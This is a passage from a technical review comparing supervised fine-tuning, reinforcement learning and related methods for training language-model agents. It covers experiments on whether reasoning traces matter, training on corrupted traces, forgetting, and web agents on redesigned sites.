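| 50% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Removing the loss on some actions helped, most of all in ALFWorld, but the proportion removed hardly mattered. Removing it on a tenth of the actions gave six of the eight points gained in ALFWorld, and removing it on 70% did about as well. That is a little odd if the action loss creates the shortcut. The models trained for five passes over the data, and action tokens are few and easy to memorise, so the change might instead help by reducing overfitting. Removing the loss on the same number of trace tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

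The remedy also helped a little in RL. With GRPO, it raised scores by an average of about 2 points on familiar kinds of task and 4 points on unfamiliar ones, across two model sizes and the three environments. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, from 0.44 to 0.52. FRODO, an older method designed to make answers depend on traces, scored slightly higher than SFT with the remedy on ScienceWorld (0.30) and BFCL (0.64). The best results came from combining the remedy with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. This combination scored 0.65 on ALFWorld, 0.35 on ScienceWorld and 0.67 on BFCL.

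With the remedy, the advantage of CoT actions over prompt actions generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with mixed results in BFCL. Agents also stopped becoming more resistant to substituted traces during training. Liu and colleagues treat the wider gap as supporting evidence rather than proof, which seems right, because the gap can also widen when prompt actions get worse. But the scores rose too, so the remedy probably did more than make prompt actions worse.

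### What a flat gap leaves open

A flat gap shows only that the overall gains don't come from agents relying more on the written trace.

The gap between success rates with and without traces could stay flat even if traces became more useful on the hardest decisions. Suppose an early agent succeeds on 40% of tasks without traces and 50% with them, and a later one on 80% and 90%. The gap is 10 points both times. If traces never turn a success into a failure, they prevent a sixth of the early agent's failures (10 of every 60) and half of the later agent's (10 of every 20), even though the later agent succeeds on most tasks without them.

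A flat gap also doesn't show that the agent picks its actions by surface patterns, because a language model does a lot of computation before it writes its first token. In the toy shop, a model could find the search box by its function without writing any reasoning, so its prompt action would be as good as its CoT action. A model that had memorised element 12 would show the same flat gap. To distinguish the two models, researchers would have to change the page and check the prompt actions again.

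The gains without a reasoning trace also appeared on unseen tasks, which is some evidence of internal reasoning rather than simple copying. But the held-out chores in ALFWorld, such as cooling an object before putting it away, share many steps with the training chores. Liu and colleagues say their findings leave open whether the models' unwritten reasoning improved, and that prompt actions are only a behavioural proxy for what happens inside the model.

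Nobody has yet reported the same test on a web agent. Web prompts are often far longer than those in ALFWorld, so if length is the cause, the effect should be stronger in web agents. Ishmam and Marino improved web agents by training them on written reasoning, but the improvement doesn't show whether the agents used that reasoning.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Another way to test whether reasoning traces matter is to train a model on corrupted ones. If a model learns a procedure by copying its steps, training on wrong steps should keep it from learning the procedure.

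In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained the models from scratch so that no pretraining could interfere. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. A line such as `create 2 3 c1 c2` means the search has added the cell at (2, 3), which is one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. Software can check every line, which is impossible for traces in ordinary English.

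In a second dataset, each maze kept its correct solution but had the trace of a different maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes that each model solved. The first three models trained on mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm, and the last two on grids with randomly placed walls.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson mazes | Depth-first mazes | Caves with loops | Random walls |
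|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | From other mazes | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes far better, although none of the traces they wrote was valid. They also did far better than the model trained without traces. The traces can't have helped by giving the steps for solving the maze at hand.

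The extra tokens may have let the networks do more computation before answering, and a model whose trace is always irrelevant can't carry a mistake from the trace into its solution. These experiments don't directly support either explanation. In smaller runs, the researchers swapped only some of the traces, and accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. Traces that are right half the time may be harder for a model to use, or to ignore, than traces that are always wrong.

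RL did not reliably make valid traces more common. After GRPO, the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces solved 89.1% of such mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, that share stayed near 98% on Wilson mazes. GRPO in these runs rewarded good solutions and gave no extra reward for valid traces.

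### Right answers after wrong steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran similar experiments on artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. A problem might say that the number of manatees in a salt marsh is three more than the number of a certain organ in each manatee, then ask for the total number of organs in the marsh. The program that generates the problems records which quantities each step needs, so it can check the whole trace. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations.

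Models trained on correct traces almost always produced a valid trace when they answered a familiar problem correctly. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. That share rose on problems harder than the training problems, to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Valmeekam and colleagues saw the same decline in trace validity when they tested their maze models on problems that required longer searches than any in training.

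Nearly half of the traces in the 31.6% had faults that a reader could spot without looking at the problem, and most of these didn't follow the required format. The rest looked fine and had correct arithmetic, but nearly all used the wrong quantities somewhere. For example, a step might add $A$ and $w$ instead of $Q$ and $w$ and still give the right number because $A$ and $Q$ are both 21. About 16% of correct answers at 23 operations came with these plausible-looking traces.

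The models had also learned a habit from their training problems, which all asked for the last quantity in a chain. When the researchers kept the text but asked for a different quantity, the model sometimes still calculated quantities needed only for the original question. This happened in 3.7% of its correct answers to standard problems with 20 operations, compared with 0.4% for the original questions, and in 9.6% for problems with more irrelevant information. So most traces adapted to the new question, but the model, which had seemed to choose only the relevant steps, was partly following a pattern from training.

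The researchers then spoiled the training traces in two ways. They gave some models traces from other problems. For others, they scrambled the words and symbols in only the first part of each trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
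| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Scrambling the first tenth of each training trace did not hurt performance, even though none of the traces that model produced passed the check. But the check fails a whole trace for a single fault, and most of the useful working remained. The model trained on traces with 30% scrambled did clearly worse than the one trained on correct traces, but better than the one trained without traces. The model trained on traces from other problems did worse than the one trained without traces, and on harder problems it did little better than always answering zero.

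### Where the experiments conflict

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested a large pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,618 long traces for maths problems, altered in various ways. The table shows its average score on four sets of maths problems. (The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.)

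| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

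Li and colleagues found that a model learned almost as much from reasoning traces full of wrong numbers as from correct ones, but very little from correct steps in the wrong order. They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of each step has little effect. After training on shuffled steps, the model imitated surface features of the traces, beginning over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait" before there was anything to reconsider.

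That conclusion is slightly too strong. Replacing every digit destroyed the model's ability to answer, so some of the content must be right. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many sound steps. Small differences between the scores also mean little. For example, the drop from 40% to 30% on AIME 2024 after training on wrong answers amounts to three of 30 problems.

All three studies found that models can learn from traces that contain serious errors, so a good score after training doesn't show that the traces were correct. Their results differ for traces taken from other problems. The maze model succeeded 83.3% of the time when trained on such traces, compared with 10.0% when trained without traces. But training on them lowered accuracy on word problems from 87.6% to 81.7%, and it left Qwen2.5-32B almost 10 points worse at maths than before fine-tuning.

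The results conflict partly because the researchers swapped different things. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole traces, so each one was still a coherent search of some maze. Li and colleagues mixed steps from different problems within one trace, and their model produced text such as "Case 2" without a "Case 1". A pretrained model has also already learned what such phrases mean and how to use them well, and training on incoherent traces can undo that.

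But Puduppully and colleagues also swapped whole traces and trained from scratch, and they got the opposite result from the maze study. The difference might come from what each model can do without a useful trace, though nobody has tested this directly. The word-problem model could already solve most of the shorter problems with no trace, so irrelevant text could add little. On the longer ones, it had to finish a chain of dependent calculations before writing its answer, which is a single number. The maze model's answer is a long series of moves, so the model can do some of the computation while writing it.

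Office and shopping tasks seem closer to the word problems in this respect. An agent looking for the cheapest kettle with at least four stars has to keep track of prices and ratings across pages, and a note about the wrong kettles would not help. Clicking an obvious button doesn't require this, so the content of the trace may matter very little.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may have done useful reasoning even if its trace is invalid. It may have worked out the answer internally and written something else. Their experiments test whether the written steps are a correct way to reach the answer. Liu and colleagues test whether changing the steps changes the action, and a trace can pass either test while failing the other.

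### Losing the habit of reasoning

Demonstrations can also teach a model to stop writing its reasoning. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the human side of conversations with an AI assistant, so other agents could practise on it. They first fine-tuned it on about 21 million examples of what people wrote next. Chat logs don't record what people were thinking, so they switched off the model's reasoning mode during this training.

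The table shows how this affected its accuracy on a role-playing test called MISTAKES, along with the median number of words it wrote before answering.

| Training | Accuracy | Words before answering |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.7 | 540 |
| SFT on what people wrote | 25.7 | 56 |
| The same SFT, then RL | 36.0 | 1 |
| Full training, including SFT on people's reported thoughts, then RL | 63.0 | 583 |

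SFT on the messages alone reduced the model's accuracy by more than half and removed most of its reasoning. RL recovered some of the accuracy but not the reasoning, and switching the reasoning mode back on at test time made no difference. The researchers then added a short round of SFT on 2,155 conversations in which people also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. After RL, this model reasoned at length again and scored slightly higher than the original.

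The model in the last row was also trained with RL, including practice at realistic user behaviour, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of those reported thoughts. The fairest comparison is with the model that had SFT and RL without the thoughts, which scored 27 points lower on MISTAKES. MISTAKES is only one test, though, and across a broader set of 23 tests, leaving reasoning on during RL raised the final score by only 1.5 points for this model and 1.8 for a smaller one.

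Still, the result should concern anyone who trains web agents on recordings of people. Like the chat logs, those recordings usually leave out the person's reasons and show only what they clicked and typed. A model that reasoned before acting could learn from them to act without reasoning, and the loss might go unnoticed on pages where the next click is obvious.

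## Whether the training method or the training data makes the difference

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually change three things at once: the objective, where the training outputs come from, and how many attempts at each problem the model trains on. Researchers have tried to vary these separately, mostly on problems that take a single response and more recently with agents that fix software bugs. None of these experiments involved web agents.

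### SFT written as a form of RL

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare the objectives by writing SFT's update in the form of an RL update. For a prompt $x$, the basic RL update follows the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

an average over outputs $y$ that the model itself writes, each weighted by its reward. SFT has one demonstrated output $y^*$ and follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. To turn this into an average over the model's own outputs, write it as a sum over all possible outputs in which only $y^*$ counts, then multiply and divide by the probability of each output:

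$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

In SFT, one divided by the model's probability for the demonstration takes the place of the reward in RL. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL that gives this reward to the demonstration and zero to every other output, including equally good ones. The reward is 100 for a demonstration with a probability of 0.01 and 2 for one with a probability of 0.5. Wu and colleagues argue that these uneven rewards make training unstable and lead the model to overfit unlikely demonstrations.

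The model would write the output with a reward of 100 only once in a hundred attempts, so its reward averages 1 per attempt, the same as for the demonstration at 0.5. RL rarely samples unlikely outputs, so it mostly leaves their probabilities unchanged, whereas SFT keeps raising the probability of an unlikely demonstration until the model is likely to produce it.

To correct this, Wu and colleagues multiply the loss on each token by $p$, the model's current probability for that token, and treat this factor as a constant during the update. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), amounts to raising the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the demonstrated token's score, the raw number that the model converts into $p$. The push is $1-p$ for SFT and $p(1-p)$ for DFT.

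| Probability of the token | Reward when SFT is written as RL | Push from SFT | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ordinary SFT on 100,000 worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five maths benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, while DFT raised it to 31.6%. DFT also produced higher average scores than SFT for the four other models tested. On HumanEval, a programming test, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

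These results support the method more than they support its derivation. The derivation concerns whole outputs, but weighting each solution by its overall probability left the maths average at 15.8%, because the probability of a long text is tiny. Only weighting each token separately worked. The main experiments also trained and tested models on maths, so they don't show whether DFT helps a model follow a changed rule.

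DFT predictably teaches a model little about outputs it gives a low probability. On Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge, SFT raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A web agent could have the same problem with a kind of menu it has never used, because if it gives the right click a probability of 0.01, DFT will hardly raise that probability.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow clipping from PPO instead. Their method stops training on a token once its probability has risen more than 28% above its value under a recent copy of the model. They trained two models on long maths traces and compared the results with ordinary SFT on the same data.

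| Average score | Qwen2.5-7B: before / SFT / clipped | Llama-3.1-8B: before / SFT / clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Six maths tests | 38.0 / 48.0 / 47.0 | 20.1 / 36.8 / 35.9 |
| Seven other tests | 59.9 / 57.9 / 61.3 | 52.7 / 50.5 / 59.3 |
| Instruction-following alone | 73.9 / 54.4 / 73.0 | 78.1 / 33.5 / 69.8 |

The clipped version scored about one point lower in maths but kept most of the instruction-following ability that SFT destroyed. When Zhu and colleagues began with a short period of ordinary SFT, the models did slightly better at maths, but their instruction-following scores fell to 55.1% and 33.1%. So the training objective can matter a good deal even when the demonstrations are identical.

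### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT objective and changed the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve sets of other questions, on subjects such as science, planning and flight booking. The model averaged 33.8 before training and 43.8 after GRPO.

GRPO sampled eight attempts at each problem, so an SFT run with one correct solution per problem used far less data. Hou and colleagues matched the data for the two methods in several ways. Matching the problems gave SFT about 15,000 examples, and matching the number of correct attempts RL had produced for each problem gave about 39,000. Matching all attempts gave about 138,000, but 71% of them ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained on those wrong attempts as if they were demonstrations.

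They also varied which model wrote the solutions. One set came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and another from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained with RL. The table shows the average across the twelve tests.

| Amount of data | Written by Qwen3-14B | Written by the RL-trained model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 (30% Qwen3-14B) |
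| As many attempts as RL | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 (10% Qwen3-14B) |

SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions closed the gap when it used the same number of attempts as RL, and came close when only the number of correct attempts matched. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which makes the standard error of the difference about 0.6, and each result comes from a single training run. This is good evidence that SFT matched RL, but very little evidence that it did better. On another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 compared with 42.5 for RL.

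Training on wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. Hou and colleagues used two language models to grade samples of the wrong solutions, and the models rated the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones left the average at 43.4, slightly lower than before.

More data also means more training, so one study ran SFT on fewer solutions, repeating each one to keep the amount of computation similar. The models did worse on the general tests, which suggests that the variety of solutions mattered. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, by contrast, eight passes over a small dataset beat one pass over a large one. The studies used different models and traces, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

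Some of the gain on "general reasoning" may also come from giving answers in a form the scorer can read. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained one 45.7%, and the one fine-tuned on a single Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%, so most of that last model's responses must have contained no readable answer. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, MMLU-Pro+, account for about 70% of the gap between this fine-tuned model and the RL-trained one. Four of the twelve tests account for nearly 90% of RL's improvement over the untrained model, and the average gain on the other eight was less than two points. The experiment still shows that SFT can match RL's results on these tests, but RL's gains were narrower than the twelve-test average implies.

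### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain more of the less common ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods used in every solution, and it found 138, including case analysis, symmetry and unit conversion. A few methods appeared very often and most appeared rarely. The data written by the RL-trained model covered 101 methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. The attempts made during RL covered 137.

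A method counts as covered if it appears at least 100 times, so part of the result follows from dataset size alone. A method used in 0.5% of solutions appears about 75 times among 15,000 examples and 600 times among 120,000, so only the larger dataset covers it, even if the mix of methods is the same in both.

A more direct test replaced solutions that used rare methods with ones that used only common methods. The table shows how often each model then used rare methods on the general tests.

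| Test | All responses: common methods only / full data | Correct responses: common methods only / full data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 455 / 550 | 40 / 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 431 / 589 | 21 / 84 |

Models evidently pick up rare methods from demonstrations and use them on other subjects. The counts don't establish how much those methods raise the overall score, because a model that answers more questions correctly for any reason will also have more correct answers that happen to contain a rare method.

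Hou and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a one-layer network in which each question has $K$ correct methods. RL learns all the methods equally, because every correct answer earns the same reward. SFT copies the proportions in its data. The SFT-trained model later succeeds on problems that need a method whose share of the data was at least $1/\log K$, and gets at most half right on problems whose methods each had a share below $1/K$. With 100 methods, those thresholds are about 22% and 1%, and the theorem doesn't cover shares in between. In practice, RL can only reward methods that the model tries, so equal learning is an idealisation.

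For web agents, a rare method might be filtering a product list instead of searching it, or editing the web address directly. A thousand demonstrations by a teacher that always uses the search box would contain neither. If Hou and colleagues are right, a developer would do better to record several ways of finishing the same task.

### When RL wrote the demonstrations

The best demonstrations in this study came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT may only have passed on a skill that RL produced. This weakens the case for SFT as a replacement for RL. The same objection applies to the Sokoban traces that Lin and colleagues used, which came from an RL-trained model.

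The data from Qwen3-14B strengthen the objection. Even with all attempts matched, training on them recovered only 2.9 of the 10 points that RL gained. Extra data added only 1.8 points when Qwen3-14B wrote it, compared with 5 when the RL-trained model did. The gap was smaller on Qwen3-8B-Base, where training on data from Qwen3-14B scored 39.7 and RL scored 42.5.

Still, skill produced by RL can't be the full explanation. Students trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B, the stronger model, learned maths about as well as those trained on the RL-trained model's solutions, but they did not improve on other subjects. The RL-trained model had started as the same model that SFT was training, so its solutions were probably familiar to the student, and this familiarity may have mattered as much as any skill they contained.

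To separate the explanations, a developer could train the student on solutions it wrote before any RL. Wu and colleagues ran such an experiment on maths. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Ordinary SFT on these raised the model's average score from 15.9% to 24.0%, half the gain from GRPO, which reached 32.0%. DFT on the same answers reached 35.4%. No RL-trained model had written any of the data, so on maths at least, a model's own correct answers can be enough. The tests did not cover other subjects, where Hou and colleagues found the largest differences.

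Keeping only correct answers also introduces a reward, because something has to check them. This experiment therefore falls between SFT and RL. Using the same method for a web agent would require a reliable way to tell whether a run had succeeded.

### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a reason why familiar data might be better. They find that a model forgets more of its earlier abilities the further its behaviour on the new task moves from where it started. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$,

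$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows large if the trained model has almost stopped doing something the starting model often did.

Suppose an untrained agent in the toy shop submits a search by pressing Enter 60% of the time, clicks the Search button 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 10%. RL rewards both correct actions, so it might leave the agent pressing Enter 66% of the time and clicking the button 33%, with 1% wrong. SFT on a teacher that always clicks the button might leave the agent pressing Enter 0.5% of the time and clicking the button 98.5%, also with 1% wrong. The two trained agents succeed equally often, but the divergence is 0.14 for RL and 2.7 for SFT, because SFT also trained the agent out of pressing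 Enter, which already worked.

RL tends to make the smaller change because it can only reinforce what the model already does. For a reward of 1 or 0, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient converges to the closest policy among all those that always succeed. (In the theorem the two models swap places in the divergence.)

"RL's Razor" compares GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on maths, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter model, and on a simulated robot arm. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the old abilities, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language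 models. When the small network was trained by SFT on correct labels chosen to minimise this divergence, it lost even less than with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL, which fits Hou and colleagues' finding that the RL-trained model was the better teacher.

To find out which part of RL limits forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own outputs and two used outputs from elsewhere. In each pair, one method learned only from correct answers and the other also learned from wrong ones. Both models trained on their own outputs forgot little, and learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting.

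Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about the model's own data. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the number game Countdown, SFT on a larger model's solutions raised its Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points without lowering that average. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference. A simpler RL method that doesn't compare attempts within a group also caused little forgetting, but it raised the Countdown score by only 7.5 points.

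However, divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. They also found severe forgetting after SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. Repeated training on a fixed sample may move the model past that policy, towards the particular answers in the sample. Generating new answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting, which fits that explanation. It also takes much less compute than generating them at every update, as RL does.

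Forgetting differs from failing to apply a new skill in new situations, but the two can overlap. In the Sokoban study, models could at first follow a prompt that renamed the moves, but lost this ability as SFT continued. Reading a changed page requires the same ability. Training that preserves it may therefore appear to improve generalisation, even if the agent has learned nothing more about the task.

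### Methods between SFT and RL

For an agent, "who generates the data" has two parts, because one model can take the actions that lead to a page and another can write the response to it. The table is adapted from a comparison in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Whose actions lead to the page | Who writes the training output | Weight on that output |
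|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | Teacher | Teacher | Always 1 |
| DAgger | Both, then mostly the student | Teacher | Always 1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Student | Student | 1 if the run succeeded, otherwise 0 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | How likely the teacher finds each token, compared with the student |
| GRPO | Student | Student | Success compared with the rest of the group |

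Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to stop errors from compounding. The student takes some of the actions, and the teacher writes down what it would have done on every page the student reaches. The student then trains on the teacher's answers. If the student opens the gift-card page by mistake, the teacher's answer shows how to get back to the search box, a step that an ordinary demonstration would never contain.

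Li and colleagues applied DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. At each turn, either the teacher or the student was randomly chosen to act, and the teacher's share of turns shrank during training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, their 4-billion-parameter student fixed 27.3% of bugs and their 8-billion-parameter student fixed 29.8%. The next-best method, on-policy distillation, scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower, and SFT and GRPO did worse still. With 500 tasks in the benchmark, the margin of error on these gaps would be over 5 points if the agents were tested on separate samples, though testing them on the same tasks should reduce it. The comparison is weak evidence about RL, since GRPO trained on only 293 tasks and DAgger on 2,338.

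*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises two objections to using DAgger with language agents. The teacher has to correct every step, often before it is clear whether the step was right, and the student also trains on the teacher's mistakes.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* by letting the teacher, a stronger model, finish the run. The student starts fixing a bug, and the teacher takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns. If the final code passes its tests, the student trains on the teacher's part. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher found and fixed it. With the same number of runs to train on, this method beat ordinary demonstrations by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter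 student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student reached 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A comparable model trained on ordinary demonstrations scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so differences in testing can be as large as the gain.

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the student only on its own successful runs, did badly in the same study and could make the agent much worse. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, had found that training on a model's own successes works much like RL. The length of the task may explain the difference. A correct answer to a science question contains few wasted steps, but a successful bug fix can include dozens. Lauffer and colleagues found that students often got stuck reading a file piece by piece, and training on such a run reinforces every repetition. They therefore removed runs that repeated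 the same action three times in a row or used more than about twenty file-reading commands in a row. A web agent that scrolls up and down a page before finding the right button would produce the same kind of data.

On-policy distillation gives a separate signal for every token, which helps with this problem. As *Act First, Reason Later* (2026) describes it for agents, the student acts and writes its own responses, and training minimises

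$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_E(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\Big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher and $y_k$ the $k$-th token. If the student gives "12" a probability of 0.9 as the element to type into, and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds $\log 90 \approx 4.5$ to the loss. A token on which they agree adds nothing. GRPO would have given both tokens the same advantage.

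The method has become popular for agents, and *State-OPD* (2026) cites more than a dozen variants, many designed for tasks with several turns. Li and colleagues point out two drawbacks. A weak student fails early in long tasks, so the teacher spends much of its time judging runs that have already failed. The method also needs the teacher's probability for every token, which developers can't get from closed models such as GPT and Gemini. DAgger needs only the teacher's text, so it works with closed models too.

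## What happens when a familiar website or tool changes

Companies redesign their websites and update their software, so agents trained on an old version have to work with a new one. Two controlled studies change the environment while keeping the tasks the same. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino) tests web agents, and *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that call software tools instead of using a browser.

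### Three sites in six designs

Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate the designs of real sites from around 2000 to 2025, such as Wikipedia in 2001. Version 6 has a plain design from no particular period. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version.

The redesigns change what an agent has to do as well as what it sees. In version 1 of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page, long articles have no table of contents, and a search must match a title exactly. Later versions suggest titles while the user types. The first three versions of the shop put product details on separate pages. Versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs on one page, and version 5 adds pop-up advertisements. Depending on the version, an average shop page has 4 to 35 elements that an agent can click or fill in, and its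 accessibility tree has about 770 to 3,070 tokens. The encyclopedia changes much less, and its longest trees are only 13% longer than its shortest.

Some tasks need one site, such as counting the sound bars that cost under $150. Others need several, such as starting on the encyclopedia and ordering the cheapest nuts from the shop. Of the 231 goals, 128 are used for training, with six versions of each making 768 tasks, and the other 103 are left for testing.

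The test has only about 100 goals, so one goal is worth roughly one point. At a score of 30%, the margin of error for one agent on one version is about 9 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points means very little. Ishmam and Marino averaged three runs, but each run used the same goals. Their published standard errors are about what you would get by counting three runs of a goal as three separate goals, so they are too small for conclusions about new goals.

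### What the demonstrations contained

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the six versions. Qwen-3 4B Thinking is a variant of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length before it answers.

| Training data | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 28.8 | 0.7 |
| Actions, version 6 only | 19.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Actions, all versions | 18.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
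| Actions and traces, all versions | 27.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Actions, traces, plans and memory notes, all versions | 37.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

Training Qwen-3 4B on actions alone, with demonstrations from all six designs, did not improve its average score, but the results differed widely between sites. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one on the news site (34.9% against 25.3%) and only about half as high on the encyclopedia (10.2% against 20.3%).

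Part of the problem may be a mismatch between training and testing. Ishmam and Marino tested every agent with traces, plans and notes switched on, but the action-only agents had trained on responses without any of these. Notes matter because an agent that doesn't write down a price before leaving a page can't use that price later.

Their tests of different combinations on version 6 support this. Qwen-3 4B scored 35.9% when trained on actions with plans and notes but no traces, and 38.5% with traces added. The gains were also largest on tasks with the most to remember. Compared with actions alone, the full responses raised the score from 21.7% to 49.3% on tasks that span several sites, but only from 42.4% to 47.0% on news tasks. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from keeping track of the task, and less from reasoning about each click.

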